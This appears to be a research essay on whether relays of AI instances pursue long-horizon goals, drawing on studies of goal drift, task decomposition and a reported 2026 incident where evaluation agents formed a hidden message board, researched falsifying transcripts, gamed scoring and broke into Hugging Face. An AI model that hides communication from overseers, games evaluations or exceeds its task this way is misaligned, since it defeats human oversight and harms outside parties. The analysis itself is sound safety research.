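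The third tendency, keeping options open, can be entirely benign in a relay. When instance 4 keeps the full invoice dates, instance 9 has more ways to match payments. A developer would want that, but would not want an instance to keep a spare copy of the firm's passwords, which also keeps options open. A general result about options therefore can't distinguish the two.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) divides the usual convergence thesis into three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The next is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue them. The strongest is that agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for existential risk need the strongest claim, and Thorstad thinks neither the theorems nor the informal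 arguments establish it. He gives the example that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

He considers the reply that AI systems may lack such scruples because training rewards the wrong thing or teaches a goal that fails in new situations. He answers that the standard examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand a good deal about morality. He told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

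That exchange is weak evidence about relays, because it shows only that the model can recognise an atrocity when someone describes one. In a relay, the questionable step may look much less serious, such as using an idle machine that belongs to another department, and the instance that takes it may have only a summary of why the rule against it exists. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a month after Thorstad's paper appeared were pursuing a narrow test objective.

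Thorstad's distinction between the claims is still useful to the firm. Buying 20 units of capacity, taking another department's machine and blocking an operator's attempt to stop the relay all fall under the second claim, but they differ greatly in degree. The firm has good reason to worry about the last two even if Thorstad is entirely right about the third claim. Showing that a relay would buy the capacity is almost no evidence that it would go further.

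### How selection can lengthen a horizon

A horizon can be a property of a single instance, but it can also come from how developers choose between models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with very small learning systems, years before relays of language models were common.

Each learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the opponent was the learner's own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current step's reward by half a point and raised the next step's by a full point, so it was an investment, much like buying extra capacity. Steady cooperation earned 0 per step, and steady defection earned minus one half. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners with $\gamma = 0$, so only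 the present reward counted, and the learners almost always defected, as intended.

Then they added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which ran many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward and discount factor stayed the same, but many learners now cooperated. A learner that happened to cooperate was already benefiting from its earlier cooperation when the outer loop compared scores, so the loop copied it. The effect was stronger with larger populations and shorter intervals.

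A longer comparison period can't be the whole explanation, because learners sometimes cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop was also responding to a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it tends to receive a reward when the loop scores it. The same thing happened without any outer loop in 10 of 30 runs of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, though only from specially arranged starting conditions. Something similar could happen in a relay, where an instance that writes careful notes has usually inherited careful notes. However, the small learners couldn't observe their own last move, whereas an instance can read the files it inherits, which should make it easier to separate the effect of its own notes from the effect of the inherited ones.

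Developers do something much like the outer loop when they choose between trained versions of a model. Suppose the quick conversion of the dates earns instance 4 a score of 10 and instance 9 a score of 4, while the careful conversion earns them 8 and 9. Training each instance on its own score favours the quick conversion, because instance 4 gets 10 for it rather than 8. But if the developer trains several versions this way and keeps the one whose relays have the highest total score, a version that converts carefully beats one that converts quickly, by 17 to 14. The developer has then selected for concern with step 85, although no instance was rewarded for it.

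Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call *context swapping*. They rotated the learners through different copies of the game, so that when one learner cooperated, the next learner in that copy benefited. Cooperation fell to nearly its original level, although it still occurred up to 20% of the time with small populations and very frequent comparisons.

In an ordinary relay, instance 4 and instance 9 are runs of the same model, so when instance 4 does careful work that benefits instance 9, selection still rewards the investment. A handoff therefore lacks the effect of context swapping, even though one instance does the work and another benefits. To reproduce that effect, the developer would have to let competing versions of the model take turns on one project and score each version only on its own turns. A version that took care over the dates would then lose 2 points, and a rival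 would gain 5.

Context swapping may not work outside a simple game. In a second experiment, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service whose learners predicted which articles people would click on. Population-based training made the learners more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only with learners that were more than 60% accurate, and context swapping didn't reduce it.

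Each learner in the game had a single adjustable number that set how likely it was to defect. The learners could acquire a habit of investing, but they couldn't represent the future or look for another method when one failed. Selection had given them behaviour suited to a longer horizon, but they didn't aim at later outcomes. A large language model under similar selection might acquire only such habits, for example keeping tidy notes and writing full dates. It might also come to aim at the finished project, because it can plan and because that aim would produce the right habits in situations that training never covered. The experiments can't settle which is more likely. They do show that limiting each instance to ten steps and scoring it on those steps isn't enough to keep horizons short if the developer then chooses between models by how well their relays finish. Developers would find it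 difficult to stop choosing models this way, because customers pay for finished projects.

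## Whether a long task can be done without anyone pursuing it as a whole

A relay that keeps finishing hundred-step projects looks like a system that aims at step 100. But success is evidence of such an aim only to the extent that a relay without it would fail. Let $L$ be the claim that something in the relay aims at step 100, and $S$ the event that the relay succeeds. A success multiplies the odds of $L$ by

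$$\frac{P(S\mid L)}{P(S\mid \text{not } L)}$$

If a relay whose instances look no further than their own handoff would still finish nine projects in ten, the ratio can't exceed 1.11, so a finished project hardly changes the odds. If it would finish only one in fifty, the ratio could be as high as 50. Soares, who thinks that doing long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same, should expect a high ratio, while Drexler should expect a low one for most useful work. Both could be right about different tasks, because the ratio depends on how far a developer can cut the work into pieces that make sense on their own.

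### Ngo's essay

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* argues that many complex tasks don't divide easily. Ngo's example is writing the post itself. For most of that time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. The impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding an idea, or how one service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote essays.

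He adds that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks, and that if many services needed those faculties, merging the services would be more efficient. His overall objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

A relay avoids part of this problem because its instances are not narrow services. One instance of a current model could probably read Drexler's report and write a reply with the whole argument in its context. The problem returns when the work outlasts the context and the next instance has to form its own impression from a draft and notes. A person who returns to an essay after a month has to do much the same, which usually slows them down but doesn't stop them from finishing.

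Understanding the whole task is also different from pursuing it. Instance 4 may need to understand the firm's entire move to convert the invoices properly, while aiming only to get its conversion accepted. So even if Ngo is right that a task needs someone who understands the whole, it may not need anyone with a distant goal.

### A million moves by separate calls

The clearest example of a long task cut into tiny pieces uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D-1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for twenty disks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used separate model calls for every move. Each call received the current position and the previous move, and returned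 the next move and the resulting position, so each instance in effect lasted one step.

The main obstacle is that small error rates compound over many moves. If a call makes the right move with probability $p$, the chance that all $s$ moves are right is $p^s$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about $10^{-456}$. For an even chance of a perfect run, the model could make only about one error in 1.5 million moves.

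Meyerson and colleagues dealt with this by voting. They gave the model the same position several times and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of every other. If the right move has a single wrong rival, a required lead of $k$ votes selects the right one with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of a perfect run rises to about 99.9%. With a lead of two votes, that chance would be about 35%.

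The formula assumes independent errors. If the model misread a particular position nearly every time, the wrong move would win the vote there. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens (fragments of words), because such answers often came with confused reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, which completed all the moves without an error, although one step took 18 rounds of voting. They cite earlier tests in which leading models, working alone, usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) but failed almost completely with more disks.

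Voting works well here because each piece is small. At an error rate of 1% per move, a call that made 500 moves would get them all right only about once in 150 tries, so correct answers would rarely accumulate votes. Voting is also harder in ordinary projects. Two instances that both convert the firm's invoices correctly will write different code, and a simple count would treat these as different answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to judge which answers are equivalent, while the compiler project relied on tests.

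### Where the plan was

None of the calls had to work out how to solve the puzzle, because every prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues included it to separate the ability to carry out a plan from the ability to think of one. The standard strategy for an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg, returning to the first after the third, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A call given the position and the last move can follow these rules without being told that the goal is to move the disks to the third peg.

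Following the rules isn't goal-directed in the sense used here, either. Suppose somebody shifts the small disk from the second peg to the third after the first move of a two-disk puzzle. The rules then require moving the large disk to the second peg, the small one to the first, the large one to the third, the small one to the second, the large one to the first, and the small one to the third. This returns both disks to where the interruption left them, so a system that followed the rules exactly would repeat those six moves forever, although three moves would have solved the puzzle.

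So a system can complete a million steps, each dependent on the last, without any part of it looking more than one step ahead. This means the number of steps alone doesn't show that a system has a long horizon. It is a weaker objection to Soares, whose argument was about surprises, because the puzzle has none.

Meyerson and colleagues accept that their method may not suit every important problem, either because the problem can't be split into simpler parts or because finding a way to split it takes too much computation. In a preliminary experiment, they had agents propose and vote on ways to split large multiplications into simpler parts, and they call the results promising. But multiplication is an easy case, since it has one right answer and well-known ways of breaking it up.

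### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought (2018), a non-profit research lab, tested a relay of people who were given problems but no strategy for solving them. It was studying *factored cognition*, the idea that many workers can solve a hard problem through small contributions. Programmers worked in sequence on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require some code. Each had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then left both to the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up. In about 47 hours of total work, they made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four.

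The poor success rate, one in ten, is weak evidence against relays. Each problem received about 70 minutes of work on average, and a single player would have needed 20 to 90. Fifteen problems had fewer than five attempts. Ought ran no controlled comparison with solo programmers, and it pointed out that some participants couldn't have solved the problems alone, which made it hard to blame the failures on dividing the work.

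Players needed several attempts to learn to improve the next person's position instead of pushing ahead as far as they could. They also couldn't be sure that strangers hadn't introduced bugs. The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line error survived to the end because nobody found it in ten minutes. Players seemed to do better when they planned the next player's turn, wrote tests, and kept a list of tasks with the good next steps marked. Seven years later, Anthropic's engineers settled on much the same methods for Claude.

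In a separate Ought experiment, groups of seven to ten participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by splitting them into smaller questions. In most sessions, participants had about 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. Ought still felt confident that its participants could learn to solve them reliably with more practice and time.

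Ought became less hopeful about harder tasks. Its *What we do and why* (2019) explains that it had stopped trying to complete tasks by splitting them up, partly because anything interesting needed an extremely large tree of smaller questions. It switched to splitting up the evaluation of finished answers, but those trees grew too. In one, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer.

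This supports Ngo more on how inefficient it is to divide up thought than on whether it's possible. Dividing it up should also be much more efficient for AI instances than for Ought's players, because an instance can read in seconds what took the players most of their ten minutes, and it has the same skills as the instance before it.

### Fresh contexts on open-ended work

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters when AI agents lose their context during long projects. The agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild command-line programs without seeing the source code, or improve small language models by further training. Whenever the context reached a set limit, the harness compacted it into a summary, usually written by the same model. The limit ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest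 limit, the OpenAI models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. At the highest, they and Claude Opus 4.6 had two at most.

The limit made no measurable difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more. Its scores on rebuilding programs stayed roughly flat. The training results varied too much to support a conclusion. The experiment was also small, with three papers, two programs and two runs of each configuration, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

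Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the design of these benchmarks. The objective never changes and the agent's progress is saved in files, so a model can recover most of what it needs by rereading them. This differs from how the Hanoi puzzle was solved. Each fresh context can hold much of the project, so the model can rebuild a view of the whole. The tasks may well require such a view, as Ngo would expect, but it doesn't seem to need to last from beginning to end.

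KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much work the rebuilding takes. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 software repairs, then had a successor continue from the same files, with or without a record of the earlier work. These are the results when the open model Qwen took over from itself:

| What the successor received | Repairs correct at the end | Median number of actions and tool results |
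|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Files and full record | 52.5% | 41 |
| Files and summary | 51.4% | 53 |

The full record is the closest here to an uninterrupted session. A summary nearly halved the successor's effort, but its effect on Qwen's success rate was not statistically significant. The success rates also overstate how well successors finish repairs, because in 61 of the 181 cases the repair was already complete and they only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases that still needed finishing, successors with files alone succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, depending on the model. The best form of record raised that to between 24% and 28%.

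Passing on more history can also lower the success rate. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models partway through similar repairs. When the stronger of two GPT-5.6 models took over from the weaker, it succeeded 67.5% of the time with the full history and 79.7% with only the edited files. When the weaker model took over from the stronger, removing the history lowered success from 81.0% to 75.4%. A pair of Claude models showed the same pattern. Because these handoffs were between different models, the figures don't apply directly to a relay of identical instances, but they do suggest that earlier reasoning is worth passing on only if it was good.

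### What the scores missed

Salle and colleagues also found that the summaries dropped rules from the task instructions, though this barely affected the scores. The instructions for rebuilding a program contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness prompted the models to keep any constraints. Models differed widely, with Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

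Something similar happened in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Summaries dropped 6% of the users' statements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues think a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, which doesn't include prohibitions. But the missing rules don't explain when agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first summary.

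A finished move is therefore poor evidence that the relay followed all of the firm's wishes. If instance 1 learns that nobody may touch the payroll records but doesn't pass that rule on, the relay could move every invoice correctly and still alter those records.

### Fixed procedures, specifications and changing aims

When the firm can give every instance an exact rule for converting an invoice, the instances are about as likely to convert all the invoices whether or not any of them cares about the rest of the move. A complete set of converted invoices is therefore no reason to think any instance does care. It shows that the instances can follow the rule and that the rule's author planned well.

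A written specification leaves more to the instances, which must choose their own tasks and work around obstacles it doesn't mention. A relay that can do this from many half-finished states is goal-directed to some degree. But the specification supplies the goal, and an instance that cares only about the next item may contribute as much as one that cares about step 100. Choices the specification doesn't cover, such as keeping full invoice dates when nothing in the files requires them, are better evidence of a long horizon than another completed item, although benchmarks mostly score completed items.

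Ngo's view of Drexler's ideas shifted as he wrote his essay, much as a project's aims can change during the work. Suppose instance 6 discovers that the new computer system can't store records more than ten years old, but the specification requires moving every record. Someone has to judge why the firm wanted the move, or the relay will either fail or quietly discard the old records. If a person makes that judgment, the person and the relay share credit for the success, but if an instance makes it well without help, the success is much stronger evidence of an aim beyond the written one.

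There is little evidence yet on relays that do this. Salle and colleagues measured which instructions the summaries lost in sessions where users steered the work, but not whether the projects then went wrong. They recommend tests in which the user's instructions change over time.

Even a good revision might require attention to the whole task only briefly. Instance 6 could rewrite the specification with the whole move in mind, and instances 7 to 10 could follow the new version as narrowly as their predecessors followed the old one. Drexler could fairly call instance 6 a bounded planning service. A lasting aim would be more plausible if several instances revised the plan to serve the same unwritten purpose. But instances of one model might also do that just because they make the same guess about what a firm would want.

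## What has been observed of goals passing between instances

If instances of one model keep making the same guess about what the firm wants, the relay will keep pursuing the same goal until something disturbs that guess. Over a long project something usually does, such as an urgent email or a lot of earlier work that suggests a different goal. Researchers first measured the effect of such disturbances within single runs, with one model working under one set of instructions. Their results suggest which faults a handoff might remove and which it might pass on.

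### Drift within a single run

*Goal drift* is a system's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund, with a model as portfolio manager. The system prompt, the standing text at the start of the model's context, gave it the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Stocks that served one goal worked against the other, so the model couldn't do both. Each step represented a quarter of a year, in which the model checked prices and then bought and sold stocks.

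Pressure arrived as news reports and emails. A model with the emissions goal might read that rival funds were earning more, or hear from a pension fund that needed the money. None of the messages told it to change its goal. The drift score compares the share of the budget that went into stocks matching the assigned goal, $\phi$, with the share in a run without pressure:

$$GD = \phi_{\text{calm}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}}$$

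If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and the two stronger models drifted most. With the emissions goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt added that this was the model's only goal. Messages were most effective when they offered the model a way to be helpful, for example to pensioners, and less effective when they made blunt demands.

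A second experiment is closer to a long project. The model had to pursue profit first, as a step towards cutting emissions, then notice when the fund reached a set size and return to cutting emissions. All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely kept to its goal through 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, Claude never put new money into the wrong stocks, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few it should have sold. The other models also drifted more by keeping old holdings than by buying new ones.

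To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues altered the record of the profit phase. When they replaced it with filler of the same length, drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of those sentences. This suggests that a model imitates its own past behaviour, and tends to do so more when more of that behaviour is in view. They call the evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

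If imitation is the main cause, a handoff could help, because instance 5 starts with the brief at the top of a nearly empty context and instance 4's habits are no longer in view. A relay might then keep to its brief better than one long run would, contrary to the usual worry about forgetting. This depends on how much of instance 4's behaviour the record preserves.

### Taking over another agent's record

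The same report describes a first attempt to test this, in which GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continued a record the other had begun. GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put some money into the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, made this their main experiment and used newer models. On their own, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B hardly drifted over thirty steps of pressure. The researchers then gave each model the record of a thirty-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue for ten more steps.

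Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Versions that reason at length before acting resisted better, but the reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude often identified the right goal and then pursued it badly. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the assigned goal. Results varied considerably between runs, and every takeover in this test started from the same drifting record, so the ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. The main result is that a model that hardly ever drifts from a clean start can still adopt another instance's drift, and this seems more likely to hold than the ranking.

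In a harder version, GPT-4o mini first spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and then ten steps in which it should have returned to the real one. Only GPT-5.1 consistently undid the drift within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others understood the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the stocks left over from the old one. Those stocks are the closest equivalent in the experiment to a relay's files. An instance may understand the current brief and follow it in its own work, but leave in place everything its predecessors built for a different purpose. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the model to use its whole budget, including what it already held. In an ordinary project, it could also be politeness or a sensible reluctance to undo finished work without being asked.

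### When the brief changes and the record doesn't

Another test kept the same model throughout. The model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then, without announcing the change, the experimenters rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. The model still had a long history of following the old instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude mostly switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

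This is close to the case of the firm that decides at step 50 to keep its old system and wants only a report. Whether instance 6 writes the report or continues the migration seems to depend on the model, and the record influences some models more than the brief does. That weakens the assurance that people can redirect a relay at any time by editing one file. It also supports the view that the carried state can contain a goal, since the old goal remained in the history after it was removed from the instructions. It is weaker evidence for a single determined agent, because the same imitation would have kept the model on any course the record showed.

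A model's obedience to its system prompt in a fresh context is a poor guide to its behaviour after a handoff. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, the two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, yet it had readily taken up inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, but still switched goals without trouble when the prompt changed.

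Inherited drift also depends heavily on the setting. In a smaller set of runs, the models managed the queue in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. Patients died, and the models received messages urging them to treat the most serious cases first. When newer models continued from a record of GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue left less room for confusion than running a fund. Drift in this setting means treating the sickest patients first, which many people would prefer to the instructions, so a model can get a low drift score by keeping to a bad goal.

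In these takeovers, the successor received the full history, presented as its own earlier conversation, whereas a relay usually passes on notes, files and a fresh copy of the brief. Notes contain fewer examples to imitate, so they may transmit less drift. But a note can state a wrong aim outright, as in the earlier example of instance 3 writing that archived invoices don't matter, and neither set of experiments covers that case. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them, so the results are better evidence of how drift can pass between instances than of how often it does in current products.

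A rough calculation suggests what a developer ought to measure. Suppose an instance that starts clean picks up a wrong aim with probability $a$, and an instance that inherits one corrects it with probability $c$. If $x_i$ is the chance that instance $i$ ends with the wrong aim, then

$$x_{i+1} = (1-c)\,x_i + a\,(1-x_i)$$

and after many handoffs $x$ settles at $a/(a+c)$. Let $a$ be 1%. If instances correct nine inherited errors in ten, about 1% of them end up with the wrong aim. If they correct one in twenty, the figure is about 17%, although each instance is just as reliable from a clean start as before. Most tests start clean, so they measure $a$ and miss $c$.

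### A goal that nobody assigned

In all these experiments, people supplied both competing goals. Goals that no person wrote down are more worrying. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that an early version of the model sometimes left notes for future instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions. This happened in artificial tests, and the attempts would probably not have worked in practice. For a goal to transfer, a later instance would also have to find the note and act on it.

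Agents found and acted on one another's notes in July 2026, in the incident that ended with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw, and had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the record. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an improvised message board in a shared system (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents posted over 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

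Many of these agents had an impossible task. The test's creators did not intend this, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents that worked this out looked for a way to cheat, and within hours some had learned how to produce the expected answers. They held back because they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer that came from the wrong method. OpenAI had set up no such check, but much of what the agents did next, including extensive research into falsifying their own transcripts, was an effort to fool this imagined grader.

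Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
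| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's technical report has a different emphasis, describing the break-in as a by-product of models trying to solve their evaluation tasks. The company's public statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, calls the actions misaligned with the goals of those tasks. The accounts are compatible, since most agents in the table were looking for both kinds of information. But Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, did much of their analysis, and they warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

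### Did the aim pass on, or arise again?

The July message board had a predecessor. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run left a note on 12 May asking other agents for a file it couldn't reach. Others found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. In early July the company took the shared system offline, and the replacement started empty. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again by a different method. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes the agents as persistent and says they "spun up a new version" of the board.

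On OpenAI's account, the old board's messages were gone, so the new agents couldn't have read about it there, although the word "persistent" suggests that they remembered it and rebuilt it. The habit may have come through the weights, since OpenAI says that it trained the research agents behind the July board during the period when the earlier one was available. Or similar agents with the same problem and the same tools may have arrived at the same solution. The founder of the main July board didn't know that others had started a smaller one five hours earlier, and it asked for help on the shared system only about seven hours after discovering that it could write there. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the cause remains open.

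Either explanation is a problem for a developer who relies on clearing the carried state. Even if the developer deleted every note after instance 6 finishes, instance 7 could still behave the same way, because the behaviour did not come from the notes.

One event in the incident looks like a handoff. About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder decided that the newcomer could take over the research, and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer called the founder its predecessor in its reasoning, and skipped an inspection that the file showed was already done. It then coordinated work by hundreds of agents and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had at some point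 received work that traced back to it.

OpenAI had given both agents the same task, so the file didn't need to pass on that goal. It passed on the project of getting round the scoring and the mistaken belief that made this seem necessary. So a subgoal that no person assigned can pass from one instance to the next in a file, and grow afterwards. The successor might have done the same without the file, since other agents got the same belief from the test's published paper. The founder also kept running for several hours, so the handoff was less clean than those in Anthropic's routine.

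### Acting for what happens after the end

Some agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had submitted their work and stopped. This could have spoiled their submissions, and they would never see the result. One noted this in its reasoning and called the act altruistic. At least in what they wrote, these agents aimed at an outcome after their own runs had ended, as instance 4 would if it kept the full invoice dates to help instance 9. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs.

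Some agents were more willing to help than others. The agent that first proposed sending information back later removed its set-up minutes before submitting, because the risk to its task outweighed the small benefit to the others. Another promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have given in after a third agent pressed it to keep its word. Many volunteers also believed that they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing an answer too early, so they had little to lose by helping.

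A commenter on a Planned Obsolescence essay by one of the investigators proposed a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This fits the first requests for help. It also fits the two thirds of agents in the table that wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, a fairly clear case of gathering resources as a subgoal. It fits less well with agents that risked tasks they might still have completed, whose behavior training may better explain. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and many may simply have treated a request on the board as an instruction.

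The agents also backed up notes so that the information would survive environment resets. For the most dangerous experiments, coordinating agents recruited others that had little budget left. This is roughly what we would expect of a composite agent if the argument about convergent incentives is right, since a composite has reason to preserve its files and little reason to preserve any one instance. The incident can't confirm the argument, because the agents would have behaved the same way if each had separately worked out that information was worth more to the others than its own last hour of running.

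### One agent, many agents, or many copies

The agents in this incident ran side by side, so they were not a relay. But they shared a store of files, as the compiler's parallel relays did, and the question of how many agents there were is much the same in both cases.

Some of the evidence favours counting the instances as one agent. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it quickly. They divided the work into lanes and handed out assignments, and some described themselves as part of a collective.

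But each agent's actions were shaped by its own context, which the others couldn't read. Under Goldberg's criterion, the agents were therefore a true multi-agent system, unlike the firm's ten instances. The agents also behaved like separate parties. They sometimes ignored one another's requests to hold off. One gave the others about forty seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked for consent to email a researcher for access to some data, then dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected.

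About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, which suggests a third description, that many copies were reacting alike. Newcomers reacted to the board with similar excitement and understood terse messages that should have been hard to follow without background. Only a quarter of the agents in the table joined because of an assignment or a division of labour, so most apparently didn't need to be told to join. But similarity can't explain everything, because the agents exchanged files, specialised, and changed their plans in response to what others posted.

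The instances are probably best described as many agents cooperating, which their similarity made unusually easy. The course of the attack after it lost its leaders fits this description. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside them ended their runs. The attack's eleven most important coordinators were all gone by then or soon after. Activity fell steeply, partly because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Some of the remaining agents kept trying until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems. The effort continued without its coordinators, but much less forcefully than one would expect if a single agent had lost only a few replaceable parts.

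After 13 July, a new set of agents rediscovered the board and took up the first group's method of signing messages. The method had therefore passed from one group to a later one through files, with no harness or developer arranging it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the new agents also took up the old aims, because these events fell outside the period OpenAI had agreed they would cover.

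The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that a later instance will expose a bad project it inherits. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried, although many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Drexler had warned that systems with the same knowledge and objectives might not check one another, and these agents had nearly everything in common. Their circumstances were unusual, however. They were in a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, and a few remarked that they had no user to tell. Instances with an obvious way to reach a person might be more likely to report such a project.

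## Tests that would show where the goal lies

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had similar tasks, a shared store of notes and, in most cases, the same weights, so we can't tell from the record alone which of these kept the project going. A developer running a relay can find out more by copying the files at a handoff, changing one thing, and comparing what happens next. Several formal tools help to choose what to change and interpret the results.

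### Changing what the actions achieve

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices for profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

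The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is usually on the right, and ice sometimes makes the mouse slip the wrong way. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will go left. A mouse that had no way to learn of the change would keep going right, but that would not be evidence about what it wanted.

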